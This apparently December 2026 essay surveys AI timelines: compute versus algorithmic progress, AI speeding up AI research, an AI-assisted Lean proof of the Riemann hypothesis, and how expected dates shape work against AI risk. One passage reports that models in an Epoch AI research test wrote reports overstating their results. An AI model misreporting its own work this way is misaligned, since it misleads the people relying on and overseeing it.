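Horizons could have grown so fast because companies used more compute, because they found better methods, or both. Outsiders rarely get evidence about which. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

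That is less than five times as much as GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier. If Anthropic's training runs had followed the fivefold yearly trend from GPT-4, they would have used over 10²⁷ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company didn't simply move the compute to a later stage. A reply points out that "most" allows exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

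These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves mainly because training runs get bigger. They can still fit the model of Whitfill and colleagues, because a final training run uses only part of a company's compute. The New Carlisle data centre could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days. The rest of Anthropic's compute is used to serve customers and do research, including experiments that test new algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better algorithms depend on ever more experiments, a shortage of chips would slow progress even though the final runs are small.

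Some evidence also suggests that the link between compute and progress is not fixed. In the model, compute that grows at a constant rate produces progress at a constant rate, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer. This could be a one-off gain, since companies can raise spending on reinforcement learning from almost nothing only once.

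The newest sign of acceleration is in pretraining. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year, which by itself wouldn't produce such a sudden change. A much larger training run or a better method might, but outsiders don't have the figures to tell these apart.

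### When AI does the research

If AI does much of the research, progress depends less on the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume otherwise in their main model, where only experiments improve algorithms and neither human nor AI labour has any effect. In an appendix, they add labour as a second input. The original result still holds if labour grows about as fast as compute, but algorithms improve faster if labour grows faster than compute.

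AI labour is growing faster than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, because each chip can now do more of this work. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. Cotra (2026), discussing the assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says its investigators think AI is probably the large majority of the reason progress is still this fast. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. But Anthropic's spending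 on compute had already been quadrupling every year for some time, and such steady growth doesn't explain a sudden doubling of the pace.

Cotra estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for better algorithms alone to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both training compute and algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. She assumed that labour and experiments contribute equally to research, so that output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. Making research two to three times as productive with the same compute therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. She allowed for ideas getting harder to find and arrived at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff, when asked, guessed about twelve times.

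Her square-root rule lets labour make up for missing compute without limit. Other rules limit this substitution, and the predicted effect of a chip shortage depends heavily on which rule is used. The table shows how much research a company would produce under three rules if it had more labour but ran the same number of experiments. *L* is labour and *E* is compute for experiments, both starting at 1.

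| Labour | Labour replaces experiments fairly easily: √(*L* × *E*) | Labour replaces them only in part: 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*) | Labour can't replace them: the smaller of *L* and *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |

In the middle case, research can go at most twice as fast until the company gets more chips. If algorithms at Anthropic are already improving two to three times as fast because of AI labour, the last column is wrong and the middle one is probably too pessimistic. A fivefold or tenfold ceiling would fit the evidence as well as no ceiling. Smart researchers can raise the ceiling by designing smaller experiments, but only as long as small experiments predict the results of large runs.

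Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such a process could keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. Better algorithms make the AI researchers more capable, but they also usually leave harder problems to solve. Progress speeds up by itself if, after both effects, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate at which new improvements arrive by more than 1 per cent. In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, the figure is well below 1 per cent, so steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

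For AI, they expressed the condition in terms a company could measure. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent, enough to double it every five points. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents came out, which doubles it about every eight points. They made this estimate in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and thought the figure had been rising.

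They also list ways the loop could weaken even after crossing the threshold. It could run short of data, or of compute for experiments, for training or for running the AI researchers. Revenue from better AI might relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips, but chips and power stations take far longer to build than software.

Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Several of her steps are guesses, and a limit on experiments would invalidate the extrapolation, though a shortage of chips for larger pretraining runs might not. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for other kinds of training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

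### How many years of delay

The table gives a rough estimate of the delay that limits on compute could cause. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so under their model the horizon doubles about as often as compute does. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, which would have to double 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The last column adds five doublings for the gap between METR's tests and research work at OpenAI, and assumes that this gap stays the same.

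| Horizon doubles every | What this would mean | Month-long test tasks | Year-long test tasks | Year-long tasks in ordinary research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | The recent rate continues | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 7 months | The 2019–2025 rate returns | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 9 months | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 25 months | Compute grows 40 per cent a year | 2031 | 2038 | 2049 |

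Growth at the rate of Epoch's October figure would mean a delay of less than two years compared with the old trend, and of one to five years compared with the recent one. The last row shows roughly what would happen if budgets stopped growing and companies got more compute only because chips got cheaper. The delay would then be 3 to 16 years compared with the old trend. An investment crash could cause such a delay, but only if it lasted and AI contributed almost nothing to research in the meantime.

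Compute limits alone therefore justify expecting a delay of only a few years, or one or two decades if spending stalls and the gap between tests and real work persists. They would hardly delay the AI that Byrnes fears, which he expects to run on a few chips. Even the latest date in the table is 26 years before Benson-Tilsen's median of 2075, so a forecast like his has to rest on the claim that AI needs abilities that more compute doesn't provide.

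## What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026, set against the predictions of delay

If AI lacks an ability that more compute can't supply, it should keep failing at some tasks. Some people who expect a long delay have named those tasks, and AI has since had a chance to do them.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never pass his test of building a billion-dollar company unaided, even with better training and supporting software. In 2025 Benson-Tilsen said that LLMs don't form new ideas for themselves. Ord was more cautious, telling Wiblin in July 2026 that AI could prove mathematical statements but hadn't shown that it could create a new mathematical theory.

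Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) has the longest list of predictions. Ruthenis thought no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI, and guessed that someone would find a different approach in 5 to 15 years. He wrote that, by default, everyone would then die within a year. In the comments, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that people could turn LLMs' skill at short mathematics and coding puzzles into something capable of taking off.

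| Who and when | Prediction or claim | By early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | The best score in 2025 was about 41% | Expected too much of AI |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Even 10,000 times GPT-4's compute will bring only subtle improvements | Large gains with about 25 times GPT-4's compute, helped by better methods | Mostly wrong |
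| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Longer reasoning won't lead to AI solving mathematics | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, but other famous problems remain open | Looks wrong |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Computers have checked several major AI proofs | Wrong for mathematics |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Reinforcement learning won't carry over well to work that is hard to check | The clearest successes are in work that computers can check | Undecided |
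| Byrnes, June 2025 | LLMs will never build a billion-dollar company unaided | The prediction has no deadline, so only a success could settle it | Undecided |
| Benson-Tilsen, July 2025 | LLMs don't form new ideas for themselves | A key step of the Riemann proof came from an LLM | Weakened |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI hasn't shown that it can create new mathematical theories | The Riemann proof settled a question that people had already posed | Not refuted |

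Ruthenis overestimated AI progress in some places and underestimated it in others. He thought FrontierMath was not that difficult and expected AI to beat it sooner than it did. In defense of his prediction in the second row, he could fairly say that he was writing about pretraining, whereas much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning. But he expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools only for fixed kinds of task.

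He also predicted, in a comment under the post, that each increase in how long AI agents could keep working towards a goal would take steeply more compute. METR's time horizons have since grown faster than before, although most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than five times as much compute to train as GPT-4 did. This is probably his most important error, because he thought the main thing LLMs lacked was the ability to stay on track through a long project.

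### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In June 2025 Byrnes answered the objection that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now. He pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, and he thought that a decade of investment in the billions might not have been enough either. He was giving an example of an answer that could stay undiscovered however much people wanted it, not predicting that AI would fail to prove the hypothesis.

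The hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. In 1859 he conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If he was right, the count strays about as little as it could.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. Their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

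The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that it was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, whose wording experts had vetted. Several independent programs then checked the reasoning, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

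This rules out Ruthenis's explanation for earlier reports of AI discoveries. He suspected that people were picking the few good ideas out of a model's output and crediting the model with them, or choosing problems they already knew were easy. A proof checker doesn't pick out the good ideas and ignore the rest, and nobody thought the Riemann hypothesis was easy. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI more often than any other problem.

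### Known tools or new concepts

The proof has three parts, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code. The first part limits how far a weighted count of the primes up to *x* can rise above its expected value. The limit is slightly more than the square root of *x* and holds throughout certain ranges of *x*, which can start as far along the number line as one likes. The second part shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line would break this limit. The third uses the function's symmetry to exclude zeros to the left. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first part.

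In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge described how he and Claude found that part. The argument is based on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related problem. Stepanov's method needs a function that is zero many times over at the same points, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas from a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude towards a realistic case that resembled the toy version.

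Ideas from the toy version led the two of them to consider a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetrical function from one setting to another. Each lift would stand in for one of the missing repeated zeros. Claude proposed using about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to astonish mathematicians, and said there were tens of such moments. By his account, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

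Most of the tools in the argument, including theta lifts, were familiar. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The argument also builds on very recent work. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related argument that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November.

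Mathematicians have had longer to study another AI proof that OpenAI also released on 6 October, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. They had long expected even this to require new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof instead relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

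The full proof could still contain something more original. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to its "new ideas" and look forward to hearing them explained, but nobody can explain them properly yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released no readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that it was about 60,000. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AIs. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses but proves none of them outright.

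The evidence so far suggests that Claude and Alpöge combined known tools in ways nobody had thought of, which is a lot of what people mean by having an idea. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof to Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a mistake. Benson-Tilsen could answer that a human expert chose the problem and found the analogy that made it tractable. But the idea of using as many as √*X* lifts came from Claude and is hard to describe as a retelling of something people had written.

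Ord's claim holds up better because he sets a higher standard. Proving a theorem, however hard, impresses him less than inventing a branch of mathematics in which people can ask new questions. He told Wiblin that for most of history mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation, until calculators took it over. Since about 1980 computers have also done most of the routine algebra. Neither change put mathematicians out of work or brought the world close to a singularity, and he thinks automated proof might likewise free them to invent theories. One weakness of this comparison is that calculators couldn't help much with designing better calculators, whereas Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can test definitively, including the improvement of AI.

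### What the proof does to Byrnes's analogy

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time, and in one way the proof supports him. If it really consists mostly of existing mathematics, people had much of what they needed for years and didn't see how to combine it. What's needed for a new AI paradigm could also be available already, without anyone recognizing it.

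Byrnes had also guessed that the proof might be elegant in hindsight. The first version is inelegant, but a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein checked that too. Alpöge expects the proof to become simpler still.

In another respect, the proof weakens Byrnes's position. He expected LLMs to be only a research tool in the search for the next paradigm, but for this proof the LLM supplied ideas that an expert in the field found astonishing. If LLMs can find hidden connections in number theory, they may also find some in the theory of learning, and the next paradigm would then arrive sooner than Byrnes expects.

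How much shorter depends on how similar the two searches are. A computer can easily check a finished proof, but half of a new learning algorithm may just look like a failure. A checker also can't tell whether an unfinished proof is on the right track, and Claude had an expert to guide it. But expert guidance isn't always necessary. Torres reports that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

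### Tests of AI doing AI research

Researchers have also tested directly whether AI can invent methods for training AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported giving models a problem that people had recently solved with a new training method. The models hadn't seen the solution, but they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models also wrote reports that overstated their results.

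This is a problem for Yudkowsky's prediction as well as for people who expect LLMs to find the next paradigm soon. People can definitely test whether a change improves training, yet the models found little improvement. Mathematics is probably different because a model can find out at once whether a proof step is valid, while each training idea takes compute and time to try. The model therefore has to choose well among training ideas before it has evidence, which is the skill that Ord thinks separates researchers from programmers.

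Two newer models did better on Epoch's task but still didn't solve it completely. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence about whether models can invent such a method. Tests of this kind don't stay useful for long, because people publish good ideas and the next models learn them.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tried a more open-ended task. They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the models couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The human researchers then judged the results and rejected both. Two questions is a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a problem may judge other work on it harshly. Still, the result agrees with Epoch's in that the agents were better at carrying out research than at deciding what was worth doing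 or judging what they had found.

Ord gave Wiblin a reason to expect such problems. He finds the best models about as helpful as a good university researcher chatting informally about an unfamiliar subject. But he expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, and others that only a specialist would notice. He thinks companies train models to give answers that users find convincing. As models get better at avoiding errors that people can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer rather than more accurate. If so, a company that relied on AI models to do its research could overestimate its progress, which would fit the inflated reports in Epoch's test.

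This is consistent with METR's finding that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic a great deal. People there can choose the direction and leave the engineering to agents, which is the division of labour the failures suggest. Alpöge and Claude worked similarly at first, but by the end Claude was supplying much of the direction too. AI can therefore speed up the development of advanced AI long before it can do without human researchers. Someone who expects a delay because LLMs lack research judgement has to assume that the people directing them won't make up for that lack.

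### How the sceptics' views have changed

Ruthenis wrote in *A Bear Case* that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and it might invalidate his other predictions. He expected that it wouldn't happen. It is arguable whether it has, since problems such as P versus NP are still open, but the events of autumn 2026 are close to what he described. By his own rule, his 2025 forecast of 5 to 15 years no longer deserves much weight unless he defends it again.

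Byrnes has kept his view. In 2025 he said that he could be wrong about LLMs and that people would find out "quite soon", and he didn't want to discourage anyone from preparing for that possibility. In 2026 he still held that LLMs would never figure things out as people do, because their abilities come mostly from imitation. The Riemann proof bears on that reason, because nobody had written it for Claude to imitate. But Byrnes accepts that a model can arrive somewhere new by making many small, familiar steps in a row. His theory doesn't settle whether the choice of √*X* lifts was such a step.

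In July 2025, Benson-Tilsen made the narrower claim that AGI wasn't extremely likely within ten years, which is compatible with dates much earlier than 2075. Ord gave his median of 2038 in July 2026. AI had already disproved Erdős's conjecture by then, and the Riemann proof came four months later. Ord had agreed that AI might soon learn to invent theories, so he has less reason than Ruthenis to move his date because of the proof.

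Cotra, by contrast, made a forecast of time horizons in January 2026 and raised it in March. The forecast had a number and a date, so she could soon see that it was too low. Byrnes's and Benson-Tilsen's claims have neither, so they can more easily keep their views, and it is harder for others to tell whether those views should change.

### What a failed prediction can show

When a prediction fails, the theory behind it becomes less likely, by an amount that depends on how strongly the theory implied the prediction. Ruthenis put roughly 80 per cent on LLMs stalling. Suppose he thought that AI had a 10 per cent chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 if they were going to stall, and a 50 per cent chance if they weren't. (Both chances are invented for illustration.) After the proof, his 80 per cent should fall to

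(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 44 per cent.

If he had instead thought the proof had a 40 per cent chance of happening even if LLMs were about to stall, his confidence would fall only from 80 per cent to 76. The same event can therefore refute one sceptic's view and barely change another's. Byrnes is closer to the second sceptic, because he always expected LLMs to do impressive things before they reached their limit.

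The proof doesn't show that AGI needs no further ideas. An AI could be superb at mathematics, as earlier programs were at chess and Go, and still be unable to learn a job over several months or recognise a promising experiment. Nor do the failures in AI research show that an idea is missing, since they involve only a few models and tasks, and LLMs were also failing at research mathematics until recently.

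Sceptics can protect a theory from refutation by choosing tests that only AGI could pass. When a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, his answers included an AI that solved coding and one that made people unnecessary for making decisions. The reader objected that an AI that could do these things would practically be AGI already. Another reader defended the list because LLMs had passed so many easier tests without becoming AGI, but accepted that people might not know AGI was close until the last moment. Byrnes's test, an LLM building a billion-dollar company, has the same drawback, because anyone who waits for that before giving up on a late date for AGI will find out too late to prepare.

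## How the expected date changes the response to the same risk

People who expect advanced AI at different dates can agree on the total danger and still have good reasons to act differently. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 per cent, but one means over the next 5 years and the other over the next 50. For simplicity, let the yearly chance *h* stay constant until the catastrophe happens or the period of *T* years ends. Then

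(1 − *h*)^*T* = 0.7,

which makes *h* about 6.9 per cent for the first person and 0.7 per cent for the second.

| | 30% over 5 years | 30% over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in the first year | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Catastrophe within ten years | 30% | 6.9% |
| Expected loss, discounted at 3% a year | 28% of the full loss | 16% of the full loss |
| Danger still ahead after a two-year project | 56% | 95% |
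| Danger still ahead after a ten-year project | None | 77% |

The difference matters most to older people. Someone with ten years to live faces more than four times as much danger on the first view as on the second, while a 20-year-old will probably be alive for most of the danger on either view.

Discounting means counting a loss for less the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, a loss 23 years away counts for half as much as the same loss today. If λ is the continuous version of the yearly chance (0.0713 or 0.00713) and ρ is the discount rate, the expected loss as a share of the full one is

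λ/(λ + ρ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + ρ)*T*)).

So although the yearly chances differ tenfold, the discounted losses differ by a factor of only 1.7. The person with the 50-year horizon should be willing to pay more than half as much as the other to remove the whole danger. Most philosophers who write on the subject think harm to others shouldn't count for less just because it comes later, and without discounting the two losses are equal.

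The constant rate is only a simplification. Byrnes expects the danger to be small until somebody finds the new method and then to rise very fast, so on his view we can infer little about the total risk from a low risk this year.

### Byrnes on a 25-year horizon

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that if AGI were 25 years away, he would be much more likely to die from it than from all other causes combined. For this to be true, (1 − *p*) × *c* must be well over one half, where *p* is his chance of dying of something else first and *c* is the chance that AGI kills him if he is still alive.

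Roughly one American 45-year-old in five dies before 70. With *p* at 0.2 and Byrnes's own 90 per cent for *c*, a 45-year-old would have a 72 per cent chance of being killed by AGI and a 28 per cent chance of dying from something else. The claim would fail for a 60-year-old, since about half of Americans that age die before 85. It also fails at 45 if *c* is only 30 per cent, because the chance of being killed by AGI would then be 24 per cent. AGI would probably still be the likeliest single cause of death, since heart disease, now the leading cause, accounts for only about a fifth of American deaths. Byrnes's remark is therefore right for most adults if one accepts his 90 per cent, and it depends much more on that figure than on the date.

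He finds it absurd that many people seem to believe either that LLMs will become AGI within a couple of years or that the whole subject is hype. People routinely plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and retirement. He thinks it makes little difference to decisions whether the timeline is 5 years or 25, since people should prepare for both.

That is reasonable for Byrnes himself, because he would study how brains produce compassion either way. It is harder to accept for a government or foundation, because a ten-year project is useless if AGI arrives in five years but could be the best available choice if it arrives in 25.

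### Projects that need decades

Benson-Tilsen thinks the date matters a great deal for what people should work on. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he says that everyone dies if AGI comes in five years, because nobody will have solved alignment by then. He points out that this doesn't make an early arrival any less likely. But many people can't do anything useful within five years, and he would rather they work on slower projects than worry about an early arrival.

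He also argues that funders can go wrong even if they all correctly agree about the date. Each funder pays for the top few projects on much the same list, and those are the ones that help within ten years, so a project that would help in 30 years gets no money. People stop proposing such projects because they don't expect funding, and funders don't mind because they see few good proposals.

An example with invented numbers shows the cost. Suppose fast projects matter with probability 0.6 and slow ones with probability 0.4, and that four times as much money does twice as much good. If a share *x* of the money goes to fast projects, the expected benefit is

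0.6√*x* + 0.4√(1 − *x*).

Spending everything on fast projects gives 0.60. The best split, 69 per cent fast and 31 per cent slow, gives 0.72, a fifth more. The first money spent on a neglected kind of work achieves the most, so some of the budget should go to work suited to even unlikely dates.

One slow project Benson-Tilsen favours is raising human intelligence. He thinks that if people can't solve alignment in time but more intelligent people could, producing them a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Any method that starts with embryos would take about 20 years to produce a researcher, so funders with a ten-year horizon would not support it.

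His own account of AI progress suggests a problem with this plan. He thinks a lack of deep original thinkers is holding AGI back, and more intelligent people could supply the missing ideas for AGI as well as for alignment. The plan works only if enough of them choose to work on safety. His other unusual proposal might help with that. He wants people to learn to understand AI researchers so well that the researchers would listen when told their success would kill everyone.

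### Spreading the work across dates

Ord's range of dates is so wide that he doesn't think anyone should plan around a single date. In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, he divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. It gives transformative AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

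In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares this to a town near a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, since it would have no time to build anything. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the extra years if the eruption comes late. Ord worries that ministers who hear "we don't know" will take it as permission to assume whichever date suits them.

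Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. He now thinks this was a mistake. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives is still easily the best choice after that loss. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

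He gives examples of what slow work can achieve. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and over 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners.

People can divide up the work of preparing for different dates. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends that people specialise, as long as somebody is working on each plausible period. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests dividing the work by position, with people at leading AI companies or in key government jobs concentrating on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on how likely each date is.

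Ord thinks governments do far too little about an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may base too many of their plans on it. If campaigners name a year and nothing happens, the public may stop listening to them. Expecting an early arrival may also lead them to compromise their principles to please companies and politicians who will have lost their influence by the time it matters. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment may have made slowing AI popular with voters.

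Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence whatever the expected date. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because "pause" suggests that work restarts automatically, whereas lifting a moratorium would require a decision that there was a compelling case for ending it. He hasn't settled where to draw the line, which could be a ceiling on what AI can do, a limit on how much it improves each year, or a cap on the computing used for AI that does AI research. He would also make legitimacy a condition, and thinks it would be extremely hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it.

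The expected date affects how a moratorium could come about. If superintelligence is two years away, governments would have to act on the evidence and institutions they have now. If it is 20 years away, they would have time to negotiate and test ways to check compliance, but would also have to keep the ban in place for much longer.

### Whether effort counts for more if AI comes early

Some people prioritize preparing for dangerous AI to arrive early, even though they think it will more likely arrive later. They give three reasons, all of which Ord accepts: the world would be least prepared for an early arrival, few others are working on it, and the systems involved would resemble those that researchers can already study.

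How much they matter depends on two things, the probability of each scenario and the good a person could do if it happened. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second of these leverage. The importance of planning for a scenario is then

probability × leverage.

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. If effort does three times as much good in that case, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the early scenario gets a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and everything later gets 0.8, so the early scenario has 43 per cent of the total. The two would have equal weight if effort did four times as much good in the early scenario. At the middle of Benson-Tilsen's 3 to 10 per cent range for AGI within 10 to 15 years, it would have to do about 14 times as much.

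The essay compares three scenarios, in which AI fully takes over AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It is a rough research note, and Forethought warns that its methods and conclusions are less certain than usual. Reducing the chance of an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one would be good. The essay estimates that this future is 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

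Experienced researchers and policymakers might manage that, because they are among the few who can start at once. Funders probably couldn't, since new organisations take years to build and train people. The essay concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI research is automated in 2 to 10 years, with direct work favoured if automation comes early in that range and funding if it comes late. Efforts to improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if automation takes more than ten years.

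A later date also gives a movement more time to grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, according to Forethought. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in eight years. But governments and other donors would probably also be doing more by then, leaving fewer good opportunities for each new person.

Two of the essay's assumptions affect how far it applies to people who expect AGI late. It rates the 2045 future lowest, largely because China would have more influence over it, but not everyone would consider that so great a loss. It also assumes that a later takeoff would be slower, whereas Byrnes expects it to be sudden. If he is right, the risk of takeover stays high in the late scenario, and work to reduce it remains valuable. Expecting AGI later would then be a poor reason to spend less on that work, although attendees at the February 2026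 summit who expected AGI later tended to favour spending less.

### The case for waiting

If AGI is decades away, people could also wait and do the work when they know more. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord called the problem of knowing too little when working early "nearsightedness". He imagined a woman who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later find that another danger was more serious, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. He thought specific research done at the time might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

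The history of AI since then supports him. The transformer didn't exist in 2014, so nobody could have studied the systems that safety researchers now spend most of their time on. Anyone who expects another paradigm change has to allow that future safety researchers may spend most of their time on systems that don't exist yet.

Ord argued that working out which direction to take, training people and building organisations are all worth more the earlier they happen. An hour spent early on recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later, and money, influence and skilled people are useful whatever the danger turns out to be. He therefore recommended a decade of mostly this kind of work, followed by more research on specific risks. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real or gives a new field academic credibility.

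Ord wrote this in 2014, when surveyed experts expected roughly human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. His median is now 2038, about 12 years away, which makes the case for specific research much stronger. Someone who still expects AGI in 2075 has a longer wait than Ord did then, so the advice to build general resources applies more strongly to them. Benson-Tilsen's interest in human intelligence fits that advice well, because more capable people would be useful against any design of AI.

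Some research has to start early because each step depends on the one before. Ord was least sure of this, and noted that examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most. But it follows from Benson-Tilsen's view of how ideas arise. If alignment needs three ideas in sequence, each as big as the transformer, Alexander's figure again implies a wait of about 35 years, and adding staff at the end would do little to make up for a late start.

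If Byrnes is right about takeoff, people who wait until they can see what the new AI is like will have almost no time to prepare. He believes researchers can study it now, because he expects it to work like the brain. Ord's warning applies here, because much of his research may be about the wrong system if the next paradigm turns out to be nothing like the brain. Byrnes would still be right that waiting is dangerous, but that would be a reason to do work that doesn't depend on the AI's design, such as planning how to test an unfamiliar AI in isolation.

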